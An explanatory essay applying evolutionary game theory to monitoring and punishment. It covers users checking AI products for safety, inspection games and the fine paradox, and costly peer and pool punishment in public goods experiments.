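| 1 | 0.5 | 8% | 81% | 10% | 91% |

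The outcome depends almost entirely on the cost of checking when the penalty is weak. Under the strong penalty, that cost mainly affects whether users of safe products check them. In the worst row, 17% of developers are safe. Lowering the cost of checking raises that share to 75%, and raising the penalty brings it to 91%.

In this model, cheap checks compensate fairly well for a penalty that is too low. This result is more useful for policy than the claim that both are necessary, because a country that cannot enforce a fine larger than the safety cost can still get mostly safe products if its users can check them cheaply.

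The paper reports that adding careful trust and careful distrust raised adoption at every checking cost. Part of the increase comes from the calculation's assumption that a newcomer picks one of the other strategies at random. Adding two strategies that involve checking therefore means more newcomers check.

To see how much this matters, replace careful trust and careful distrust with two exact copies of Tit-for-Tat. The copies save nobody a single check. At v = 0.1, users adopt in the following shares of rounds:

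| Strategies available besides blind trust and refusal | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 37% | 3.5% |
| Tit-for-Tat and two copies of it | 75% | 9% |
| Tit-for-Tat, careful trust and careful distrust | 79% | 20% |

When monitoring costs are low, almost all of the increase in adoption comes from having more strategies in the model. When they are high, most of the increase comes from checking less often, but adoption stays low. The claim that trust strategies promote adoption is therefore safest at intermediate costs, and a fair test would hold constant the share of newcomers who check.

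### Conditions that point the wrong way

The finite-population analysis lists eleven conditions under which one strategy has the advantage over another. The five conditions for developers follow from the payoffs, but the six for users do not.

Four of the listed conditions have the direction reversed. According to the list, users of safe products move from blind trust to refusal if b_u is above zero, and from blind trust to Tit-for-Tat if ε is above zero. But a user who refuses a safe product gives up 4, and one who starts checking it loses ε and gains nothing. The two conditions for moving away from blind trust when developers are unsafe are reversed in the same way. Reversing the arrows corrects all four, so this may be only a layout error.

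Given the payoffs, users of safe products prefer to adopt without monitoring, which is why trust is fragile when penalties are weak. Bashir and colleagues instead take the conditions to mean that users naturally prefer adoption and basic monitoring.

The other two conditions concern the moves from Tit-for-Tat to careful trust and to careful distrust. Both include the developer's safety cost, which doesn't affect what a user earns. In the main example, careful trust is better than Tit-for-Tat under the printed condition only if ε is below 0.18. Under the payoff table, it is better with safe developers at any positive ε, because it checks less often and is otherwise identical.

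None of this affects the three stable outcomes, which rest on a separate calculation that agrees with the payoffs.

### Learners who rely on their own experience

Because people do not always know what others earn, a third set of simulations has users and developers learn by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each of the 100 users and 100 developers keeps an estimate of what each strategy earns. After every encounter, they move the estimate for the strategy they used 5% of the way towards the payoff they received. They normally use the strategy with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time they pick one at random.

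The penalty was 0.1 again, and the results are averages over ten runs:

- At ε = 0, developers became safe, and users divided themselves evenly among the four strategies that adopt.
- At ε = 1, blind trust increased, but careful trust held its share and developers stayed safe.
- At ε = 1.5, careful trust declined and more developers became unsafe.
- At ε = 2, Tit-for-Tat and careful trust soon died out, developers became unsafe and users ended up refusing.

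The result at ε = 1 is odd. Careful trust then earns less than blind trust, whether the developer is safe (3.525 against 4) or unsafe (−1.08 against −0.8). No user who knew the payoffs would choose careful trust, and the same costs led to collapse under the replicator equations.

Slow learning probably explains it. A user who has settled on careful trust tries blind trust in only one encounter in a hundred, and each try moves her estimate only slightly. If her estimates started at zero and every developer was safe, she would need 42 tries, or about 4,200 encounters, to discover that blind trust is better. Until then she keeps checking, which helps keep developers safe. At ε = 2 the advantage of blind trust is larger, and 29 tries would be enough. It is unknown how long safety would have lasted at ε = 1 in a much longer run.

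Random exploration also directly makes 3% of users check, because three of the five strategies involve checking. This is well below the 11.4% at which safety becomes the better choice for developers. If everyone else trusted blindly, learners would have to pick at random about 19% of the time for exploration alone to reach that threshold.

Exploration also keeps at least 2.5% of developers unsafe at any moment, so users always have a reason to check, though a weak one. At 2.5%, careful trust beats blind trust only if a check costs less than 0.04.

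All three methods give poor outcomes when monitoring is costly and penalties are weak, but they differ in how high the monitoring cost must be. At ε = 0.5, populations of 100 imitators already spent most of their time in the collapsed state, while the replicator equations still gave cycles. The learners avoided collapse even at ε = 1. Estimating the threshold for a real market would first require finding out how its users learn.

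### Developers who never change their minds

The paper lists its limits: all users are alike, all developers are alike, the regulator is only a number, and there are few strategies. The small number of strategies matters most because it affects the conclusion about vigilance.

A developer in this model is safe in every round or in none, so one check reveals which type it is. A user who checked once in the first round, and then adopted or refused for good, would earn 4 − 0.1ε with a safe developer and −0.08 − 0.1ε with an unsafe one. She would do better than all three of the model's checking users, and her strategy would be worth using for values of ε up to 6, compared with 0.66 for careful trust. A careful truster's later checks provide no new information here, so we cannot use the model to determine whether users need to keep checking.

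Users would need to keep checking if a developer could behave like the exploiter among repeated partners, staying safe only until a user stops checking every round. Against a user who checks only once, this developer is safe for one round and unsafe for nine, earning 38.6 over the relationship, compared with 35 for an honest developer. Against a careful truster, who checks a quarter of the time after the third round, it earns only about 24 because she usually catches it within a few rounds. This kind of cheating would earn more than honesty only if she checked fewer than about 4% of the later rounds.

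This is a much stronger argument for occasional checks than anything in the stability analysis, and it applies especially to AI products. A developer can change a model after a customer has tested it, and the customer may not notice an update that saves the developer money. The clinic tested its summaries carefully in the first month, but those results may not hold after an update.

When penalties are weak, adding such developers would probably make cheap checks secure more safety, since users would have a reason to keep checking after the first few rounds. The cost of a check would also matter for longer. But with v above c, even these developers would gain nothing by turning unsafe, provided the penalty applies to every unsafe product whether or not a user reports it.

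## Inspectors who choose whether to look

The clinic's developer faced a penalty of fixed size, and nobody had to decide whether to enforce it. Most real penalties depend on an inspector. A factory that switches off its waste-water filter saves money and pays a fine only if an inspector visits. But an inspector who visits a factory with a working filter has wasted a day.

In the inspection game, a firm saves c by violating a rule and pays the fine F if an inspector looks. The inspector pays ε to look and gains w from catching a violation, perhaps as a bonus or as credit with her superiors. With c = 0.5, F = 5, ε = 1 and w = 4, the payoffs are:

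| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | firm −4.5, inspector 3 | firm 0.5, inspector 0 |
| **Firm complies** | firm 0, inspector −1 | firm 0, inspector 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If inspectors always look, firms comply, so inspectors stop looking, so firms violate, and inspectors start looking again. The only equilibrium has both sides mixing. Firms are willing to mix only if violating and complying pay the same, which requires the saving c to equal the inspection rate times F. Inspectors are willing to mix only if the violation rate times w equals ε. Therefore:

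- inspection rate = c/F = 10%
- violation rate = ε/w = 25%

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, which has some odd consequences:

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Fine doubled to 10 | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of complying halved to 0.25 | 5% | 25% |
| Inspector's gain doubled to 8 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Inspection cost doubled to 2 | 10% | 50% |
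| Inspection cost raised to 5 | 0% | 100% |

Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate but doesn't change how often people violate. If the cost of inspection, ε, doubles, violations also double, while the inspection rate stays the same as long as ε is below w. Once ε exceeds w, nobody inspects and everybody violates, however large the fine.

When users and developers met under a fixed penalty, safety was stable if the expected penalty v was larger than c. Here the fine is 5 and the chance of being fined is 10%, so v is 0.5, equal to c. Doubling the fine to 10 halves that chance to 5%, so v is still 0.5. Inspectors who follow their own interest always bring v back to c, so a legislature cannot push v above c by raising the fine.

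### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument famous in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't depend on the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as given, because the police patrol more when people speed. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

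Tsebelis argued against the economic theory of crime, in which a criminal weighs the gain against the expected punishment, so harsher punishment means less crime. He accepted that this could be true in the short run. But once people commit fewer crimes, the police have less reason to patrol, and they cut back until crime returns to its old level. Rewards for good behaviour fail for the same reason. He extended the argument to regulated industries and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

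As evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that harsher penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because poor data could also hide a real effect.

Tsebelis also argued that the result would hold with many kinds of crime, but his proof relies on a false claim. He states that a two-player game has exactly one mixed equilibrium if it has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises. Such a game can have infinitely many mixed equilibria if one player has two identical options. The fine paradox still holds in simple cases. If firms can break either of two rules and an inspector can check only one at a time, the numbers above give 25% of firms breaking each rule, and raising either fine doesn't change either share.

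The paradox depends on two other assumptions. The first is that inspectors can look as often as they like. Suppose they have the staff to visit only 8% of firms. At a fine of 5, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 a firm saves by violating, so every firm violates. At a fine of 10, inspectors need to visit only 5% of firms to make violating unprofitable, and violations drop to 25%. A larger fine can therefore greatly reduce violations where inspectors are overstretched.

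The second assumption is that the inspector's gain doesn't depend on the fine. If her gain of 4 is an 80% share of a fine of 5, doubling the fine raises her gain to 8 and halves violations. The standard result therefore holds for inspectors whose reward is fixed, but not for a regulator funded by fines.

### How behaviour circles

Let s be the share of firms that violate and i the share of inspectors who look. The replicator equations are

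s(1 − s)(0.5 − 5i) for firms, and i(1 − i)(4s − 1) for inspectors.

Violations spread when fewer than 10% of inspectors look, and inspections spread when more than 25% of firms violate. The two shares cycle around the equilibrium without approaching it. Over a full cycle, each share averages its equilibrium value, because a strategy whose share ends where it began must have earned the same on average as its alternative. Screening and honesty followed the same pattern when the habit of checking had to spread.

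Now suppose the population is at its equilibrium when the fine doubles to 10. Violations first fall from 25% to 14%. Inspectors then inspect less, and violations rise to 39% before falling again. They continue to swing between 14% and 39%, averaging 25%. An official evaluating the new fine would call it a success after the first fall but would conclude at the peak that it had caused violations.

Random experimentation turns these circles into spirals that settle down, as it did for users and developers. In the simulations in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), players responded to the average of everything they had experienced. Their behaviour swung widely when they made no errors, but the swings soon vanished once the researchers added noise.

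### Inspectors who commit to a rate

Suppose an agency announces that it will inspect 11% of firms, chosen at random, and firms believe it. The expected penalty is 0.55, more than the 0.5 they save by violating, so all of them comply. At a fine of 10, the agency would only need to inspect 6%. A higher fine still reduces the inspections needed, but violations are now zero instead of 25%.

This is inspector leadership, one of the main topics in the literature on inspection games. According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. A 1995 version of the same title, by Avenhaus and colleagues, defines leadership as announcing a strategy and committing to it.

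Tsebelis considered an inspector who moves first and concluded that this made no difference, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating and the police would then want to patrol less. But these police haven't committed to a patrol rate, since they can still lower it. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If she commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally while inspections remain, whereas without commitment it sometimes violates. The schedule must be random because a factory that knows which day the inspector is coming will run its filter only on that day.

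The agency must also want compliance. An inspector who gains only from catching violations would do best to commit to an inspection rate just under 10%. Every firm would then violate, and she would earn almost 0.3 per firm. At 11%, no firm would violate, and she would lose 0.11 per firm. She prefers to deter violations only if each one reduces her payoff by more than about 0.4, whether or not she catches it. In general, this threshold is w × c/F, the gain from a catch times the inspection rate needed to deter violations. Rewarding inspectors for catches lowers violations when they cannot commit to a rate, but gives them a reason to tolerate violations when they can.

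Even an agency with the right motives finds it hard to keep its promise to inspect, because its inspectors check firm after firm and find nothing. Anyone who wants to cut the budget can argue that the last thousand inspections were a waste, which is true of each inspection considered separately.

*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) looks at a related case, in which one inspector plans far ahead while a population of would-be offenders adapts with limited rationality. Under the replicator equation for firms, such an inspector could cut violations from 25% to 1% in about 35 units of time by inspecting a steady 12% of firms. Inspecting 20% would achieve the same cut in 7 units, after which inspecting 10% would be enough to keep violations at 1%. Both plans use the same number of inspections over the 35 units, but the second results in far fewer violations.

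Inspectors can also miss violations. If an inspector detects only half of the violations present when she inspects, as could easily happen to an auditor of an AI system, she has to inspect twice as often to deter firms. Each inspection also benefits her half as much on average. If she cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, inspections therefore rise to 20% and violations to 50%.

### When the same two players meet again

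In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), the first exchange about Tsebelis's article, William Bianco objected that the game should be repeated. Repetition does permit better outcomes. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) studies an employer who can inspect and a worker who can shirk. Working costs the worker 15 and brings the employer 40. The employer pays a wage of 20 unless an inspection, which costs the employer 15, catches the worker shirking. Catching a shirker therefore costs the worker 20 and saves the employer 20, so in the one-shot equilibrium inspection and shirking each occur with probability 15/20, or 75%.

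When the two meet repeatedly, the employer can stop inspecting and let the worker shirk in, say, every tenth round. If she shirks in any other round, or if he ever inspects, both return to the one-shot equilibrium for good. Under the conditions that Nosenzo and colleagues give, neither gains by breaking this arrangement if the chance of another round is at least about 93%. The worker must be allowed to shirk occasionally, because otherwise she would earn no more than in the one-shot equilibrium and would have nothing to lose by shirking.

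This works because the employer can tell from his revenue whether she worked, even when he doesn't inspect. Inspection gives him proof that he can use to withhold the wage. An environmental inspector who stays away may have no idea what is flowing into the river, so repetition helps her much less.

### Did fines deter more than predicted?

Heiko Rauhut, a sociologist, tested the fine paradox directly. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced an experiment in which some people could steal from each other and others could pay to catch them. Rauhut and Junker give the details. (Both papers report 196 participants, so they probably describe the same data and should count as one test.)

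Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 periods, the computer put them into new groups of four, with two possible thieves and an inspector for each. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to look and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in the mild version and 25 in the harsh one. Some participants played 15 periods with the mild fine and then 15 with the harsh one, and the rest played them in the reverse order.

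The theory predicts that half of the possible thieves steal under either fine. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the period averages:

| | Predicted | Fine raised halfway | Fine lowered halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, mild fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, harsh fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, mild fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, harsh fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

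The harsh fine reduced thefts by about 20 percentage points in both orders, although the theory predicted no change. Inspections also fell, as Tsebelis would expect, but by only 10 to 17 points instead of the predicted 63.

People responded to incentives in the right direction but not very strongly. During the first 15 periods, in the group that began with the mild fine, a theft earned about 2 points on average after expected fines, yet roughly four in ten people did not steal. Under the harsh fine, a theft lost the thief about 4 points on average, and roughly four in ten people stole anyway. Inspectors continued to look more often than was profitable, and the extra inspections kept thefts down.

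Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. In their simulations, players whose decisions were about half random came close to the observed rates. They acknowledge that their result depends on the kind of noise they chose, but a different kind has a similar effect in the factory example. Suppose that firms and inspectors each choose between their two options by the Fermi rule with β = 2. Violations and inspections then both fall when the fine rises, as they did in Leipzig. Raising the fine from 5 to 10 reduces the share of firms that violate from 14% to 6% and the share inspected from 29% to 18%.

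Another explanation is slow learning, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on large fines. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game, and 15 periods may be too few for inspectors to discover that they can look less often. Tsebelis had conceded a short-run effect from the start. The deterrent effect should last if it comes from noise, but fade as inspectors adjust if it comes from slow learning. An experiment with several hundred periods could distinguish the two explanations.

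### Fines and bonuses

In Nosenzo and colleagues' repeated game, employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the predicted 75%, but workers shirked only 46% of the time. Some employers could also spend points to punish a worker after an inspection. A selfish employer in a single round would never do so, so the one-shot theory predicts no effect. Shirking nevertheless fell to 29% when each point spent took three from the worker, though it did not fall when each point took only one.

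Rewards on the same three-to-one terms also brought shirking down to 29% if the employer had to inspect first, and to 15% if he didn't. Punishment worked no better without the inspection requirement. Employers kept all of the gains from punishment but shared the gains from rewards with their workers. A regulator could use rewards without inspection only if she could tell, without inspecting, who had complied.

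Bonuses did worse in a separate experiment, reported in *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014). There the theory predicts that fines deter shirking and bonuses encourage it. If the employer collects the fine and pays the bonus himself, the reason is that a fine makes catching a shirker more profitable, while a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who is working. In the factory example, an inspector who had to pay 1 to every compliant firm she visited would inspect only if the violation rate were at least 40%, up from 25%.

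Fines deterred shirking in that experiment. Bonuses did not make people work harder, according to *Bankers, beware*, a university briefing by the same team, and joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. This gain came partly at the expense of workers, who earned less than they did without fines. Bonuses may have had two effects that offset each other. A bonus gives the worker a direct reason to work, which people in these experiments clearly notice, but it also gives the employer a reason not to inspect.

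## Groups in which punishing free riders is costly

Inspectors are paid from outside the game, but farmers who share an irrigation canal may have no inspector. If one of them skips the annual cleaning, a neighbour has to confront him. She spends an evening and risks a quarrel, while everyone else benefits from the cleaner canal.

The public goods game describes such a group. Each of n members can contribute c. The total grows by a factor r, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets rc/n of her own money back, so contributing costs her c(1 − r/n) on balance. Punishers also contribute, and then pay k per free rider to fine each one f. If w of the other members are punishers, contributing pays when

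w·f > c(1 − r/n).

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, use n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, k = 0.3 and f = 1. Contributing then costs 0.4 on balance, so one punisher in a group is enough to make free riding a bad idea:

| Group of five | Contributor earns | Punisher earns | Free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 contributors, 1 free rider | 1.4 | – | 2.4 |
| 2 contributors, 2 punishers, 1 free rider | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
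| 1 punisher, 4 free riders | – | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| No free riders | 2 | 2 | – |

In the second group, the free rider would have earned 2 by contributing. But the two contributors who left the fining to others earned 0.3 more than the punishers. They are second-order free riders, people who cooperate but leave the cost of enforcement to someone else.

When groups form at random from a large population, contributing earns more than free riding as long as more than 10% of people are punishers, since a free rider then meets more than 0.4 punishers on average. Plain contributors earn more than punishers by 1.2 times the share of free riders, so plain contributors gradually replace punishers. Once punishers fall below 10%, free riding spreads, and the remaining punishers have more and more people to fine. A lone punisher in a population of free riders loses 1.6 per game while almost everyone else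 earns 0, so punishers can't easily come back.

### Costs that vanish and costs that stay

The gap in earnings between plain contributors and punishers shrinks as free riding becomes rarer, from 0.12 when 10% of people free ride to 0.012 when 1% do. When nobody free rides, the two earn the same, and only chance can replace one with the other. Punishers lose earnings only when there is someone to fine, just as a company in an AI race accepts a delay only when it sanctions a reckless rival.

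Suppose instead that punishers have to walk the canal every week to see who has done his share, or pay a guard in advance. They bear this cost even if everyone behaves well, so contributors who don't punish always earn more than punishers. Imitation then tends to make punishers rarer, even in a population where everyone contributes.

The next table gives the chance that one plain contributor takes over a population of punishers in which nobody free rides. It uses the Fermi rule and a standing cost of 0.3 per round.

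| Population | Contingent cost only | Standing cost, β = 0.1 | Standing cost, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 26% |

A larger population protects punishers against drift but does almost nothing to protect them against a standing cost.

Real groups always have some misbehaviour, if only by accident. If members fail to contribute 2% of the time and punishers fine every failure, punishers earn 0.024 less than plain contributors. Under the replicator equation, their share takes about 183 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%. With the standing cost added, the same fall takes about 14 units.

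Most models of punishment assume that finding out who contributed costs nothing. This favors punishers, because it removes the cost that hurts them most. Tit-for-Tat players had the same problem when they had to pay each time they checked a partner's behavior and unconditional cooperators did not.

### Competition between groups

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) asked how people could evolve to punish strangers they will never meet again. Their answer relies on competition between groups, in which cooperative groups tend to displace uncooperative ones.

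Competition between groups does not easily sustain contributions without punishment. In the worked example, a contributor earns 0.4 less than she would by free riding, however rare free riders are, while a punisher earns only 0.024 less than a plain contributor when 2% of people free ride. A modest advantage for cooperative groups can outweigh the punisher's disadvantage much more easily than the contributor's. Hauert and colleagues argue that selection against punishers within a group is weak when punishers are common, and that selection among groups may overcome it.

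The argument depends on the cost of enforcement being contingent. When the weekly walk along the canal is included, the disadvantage is 0.324, close to the 0.4 that made contributing so hard to sustain.

Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but competition did not affect how much they punished cooperators. Both results fit the theory, though people who want to beat another group might behave this way whatever their evolutionary history.

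### The freedom to stay out

Hauert and colleagues found that costly punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In their model, players can decline to join the group and earn a safe income of 1. Players who join each earn 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if everyone free rides.

When free riders are common, staying out pays better than joining, so people leave. Most groups are then very small. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 she puts in, so contributing pays without any fines. Cooperation spreads, groups grow, and free riding becomes profitable again. Punishers can gain a foothold while groups are small, because there are few people in them to fine. With 100 players and rare experiments, the long-run shares of time are:

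| Version of the game | Punishers | Plain contributors | Free riders | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must join | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Joining is optional, nobody punishes | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Joining is optional, punishers fine free riders | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The last row shows a drawback of making participation compulsory. Fining people who stay out makes a punishing population harder to displace, but it also gives punishers many more people to fine at the start, when punishers are rare.

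Fining contributors who fail to punish makes hardly any difference. A punisher can only notice such a contributor when there is a free rider to punish, and the three types rarely coexist. So a contributor who doesn't punish still takes over a population of punishers with 1% probability, free riders follow, and the cycle starts again.

Here too, punishers see everyone's contribution for free. If they had to pay 0.1 for this information each time a game took place, the same calculation would reduce their share of the time from 72% to about half, even though 0.1 is only 5% of what a member of a cooperative group earns. If they had to pay 0.3, their share would be about a quarter.

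Opting out is also impossible in some of the cases people care about most. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

Personal fines of this kind are called peer punishment. In pool punishment, members pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) let the two forms of punishment compete in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*.

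Their game differs slightly from the one above. Each contribution goes only to the other members, so contributing costs the full 1. A member of the fund also pays G = 0.7 in advance, and each free rider loses 0.7 for every funder in his group. The safe income is again 1. If everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3, which is still better than staying out. In general, the fund has to satisfy

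safe income < (r − 1)c − G,

so here it can cost up to 1 per person. Peer punishers need only a safe income below (r − 1)c, because their costs disappear once everyone contributes.

With 100 players who always copy whoever earns more, and very rare experiments, the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues give these long-run shares:

| Enforcement available | If non-funders pay no fine | If non-funders pay the same fine as free riders |
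|---|---|---|
| Pool only | pool punishers 14% | pool punishers 100% |
| Peer only | peer punishers 94% | – |
| Both | peer punishers 95%, pool punishers 0.3% | pool punishers 100% |

The outcome depends on whether players who don't pay into the fund are fined. If they aren't, a contributor who stops paying saves 0.7 in every game. If they are, she still saves 0.7 but loses 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so a standing cost doesn't prevent cooperation when refusing to pay it costs more.

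Fining second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, has no effect on the results under peer punishment, because when everybody contributes, someone who would never punish looks exactly like someone who has had no occasion to. If punishment is paid for through a fund, a missing payment is visible even when there is nobody to punish. A fund also removes the need for a third layer of people to punish those who don't punish non-punishers, and so on. The same payment supports fines on free riders and on people who don't pay into the fund, so anyone who leaves either job to others has not paid and can be fined for it.

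*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) similarly finds that pool punishment lasts in structured populations only if sanctions are strong enough to stop second-order free riders from prevailing, according to the summary in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*.

People earn 1.3 each under this stable arrangement, when they could earn 2 under peer punishment. However, in simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, cooperation under peer punishment broke down when people experimented at random about 1% of the time, while pool punishers who fined people who did not fund the pool withstood much higher rates.

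Neither system survived when everyone had to join. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open how a fund gets started and who watches the people running it. In their model, the fund catches every free rider and everyone who doesn't pay into it, and it raises whatever it needs at a fixed price. Corruption, such as a canal guard taking bribes, would considerably change the costs and benefits.

### Ways to make punishing cheaper

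A lone punisher facing four free riders incurs a cost of 1.2 and changes nothing. She could instead wait until enough others are ready to join her. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model this strategy in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, noting that people often gang up on free riders when doing so is worth the cost. Waiting protects rare punishers from ruinous costs, but they need some way to find out who else is ready. If signalling is costly in every round, they again bear part of the cost even when they punish no one.

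Members can also punish only occasionally. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, each member of a group of 25 punishes with a probability of about 10%, which gives a free rider roughly a 90% chance of meeting at least one punisher. Cooperation reached nearly 95%. Each fine costs the punisher 0.3, so punishing one free rider would cost the other 24 members 7.2 in total if they all did it, but only 0.72 on average at this rate. A member who checked for free riders only when she intended to punish would also save 90% of her checking costs, though she would still earn less than a member who never checked.

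*When Punishment Pays* argues that many repeated games have no second-order dilemma. In its worked example, imposing a fine costs the punisher 0.3. If the fine persuades the free rider to contribute from then on, the punisher's share of the pot rises by 0.6 in every later round, which more than covers the cost in the first of those rounds.

This is a good reply to the claim that punishers must be altruists, but it doesn't remove the free riding, because the other three members also gain 0.6 per round without punishing anyone. As in the snowdrift game, each of them would punish if nobody else did, but would rather somebody else did. As with screening, checking stops being worthwhile once everyone behaves well.

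Recent theoretical models mostly change the benefits of cooperation. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, add feedback from the state of the system to the game. They find that this feedback can partly ease second-order free riding under certain conditions, and that the result holds when they vary the cost of punishing and the fine. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) makes the factor that multiplies contributions depend on the mix of strategies, and looks for conditions that would have the same effect.

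Such a return could offset the cost of punishing. Suppose that, in a group of five with one free rider, turning a plain contributor into a punisher raises the factor from 3 to 3.4. Each member's share of the pot then grows by 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 the punisher spends on the fine. Few real groups are likely to see such a gain, since the extra punisher would have to make everyone's contributions 13% more productive.

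### Free riders who hit back

So far only contributors have punished, but a free rider could also fine the people who fined him. Sigmund and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility out.

The cost of punishing free riders matters most when punishers are still trying to become established. In the optional game, suppose a group consists of one punisher and one free rider. The pot gives each of them 1.5. After contributing and paying to fine the free rider, the punisher has 0.2 left, while the free rider has 0.5. If he fines her back on the same terms, she ends up with −0.8 and he with 0.2. A punisher among four free riders who all fine her back would lose 5.6.

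But retaliation has its own second-order problem, because the free rider who retaliates loses 0.3 to discourage a punisher, and all the other free riders benefit. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports finding no evolutionary setting in which punishing contributors could evolve without some additional benefit. It hypothesizes that punishers gain social status whether they punish contributors or free riders. People punish contributors more in some places than in others. The chapter contrasts Boston and Melbourne, where cooperation is profitable and people do so less, with Athens and Istanbul.

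*A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) describes an experiment in which Nikiforakis added a second stage where people could punish their punishers. Cooperation fell significantly, and groups did worse overall than groups without punishment. Many punishment experiments avoid this problem by hiding who punished whom, but real neighbours can't hide it.

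### How much does a fine have to hurt?

In their experiment, Nikiforakis and Normann varied how much a participant lost for each unit another member spent on punishing them. They put 120 participants into fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Everyone received 20 units per round, and each unit that a participant contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group.

| Target's loss per unit spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed nothing, last two rounds | Contributed everything, last two rounds | Average earnings per round | Earnings, last five rounds |
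|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 79% | 2% | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 40% | 15% | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23% | 35% | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 2% | 52% | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 6% | 75% | 28.1 | 29.1 |

Someone who keeps all 20 units gains 12 by doing so. The other three would each have to spend 4 units to cancel this gain at the one-for-one rate, but only 1 at the four-for-one rate.

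Contributions rose over time only when each unit spent on punishment took at least 3 units from the person punished. People spent less on punishment as it became more effective, with total spending of 300 units at the one-for-one rate and 102 at four-for-one. At every rate, spending fell sharply in the second half of the experiment, as expected when behaviour improves and there is less to punish.

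The version published in 2007 reports that punishment reduces welfare when it is below the threshold of effectiveness, but the loss was small. In the 2005 figures, only the weakest punishment lowered average earnings, by about 2%, and even those groups earned more than the groups without punishment in the last five of the ten rounds. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* notes that groups need many interactions to recover the costs of punishing, and people in a village interact far more than ten times.

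The exact threshold is also uncertain, with six groups at each rate. Average contributions in the one-for-one groups ranged from 2 to almost 16.

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* varied the price of punishing in groups that passed through several generations of participants. At 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents, they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. The effect of a high price may therefore take some time to appear, and an experiment of ten rounds with the same people could miss it.

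*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) makes the theoretical point that punishment is likely to fail when it costs more than the fines it imposes, even if every contributor accepts a share of the cost so that there are no second-order free riders.

In all of Nikiforakis and Normann's groups, the computer showed everyone's contribution to everyone else for free. Their threshold therefore accounts only for contingent costs, and it would probably be higher if people had to find out who was cheating.

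### Police in the laboratory

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues with real money. Each member of a group of five could contribute €0.50, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among those who took part. Anyone who stayed out received €0.40. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to take €1.00 from one free rider. A pool punisher paid a tax of €0.50 to the "police" in advance, and every free rider lost €1.00 for each taxpayer.

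The main game lasted 25 rounds. From round 11, people who contributed but did not punish paid the same fine as free riders. In the eight groups that had both systems, taxpayers were in the majority in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. No more than two people used peer punishment in any of those rounds.

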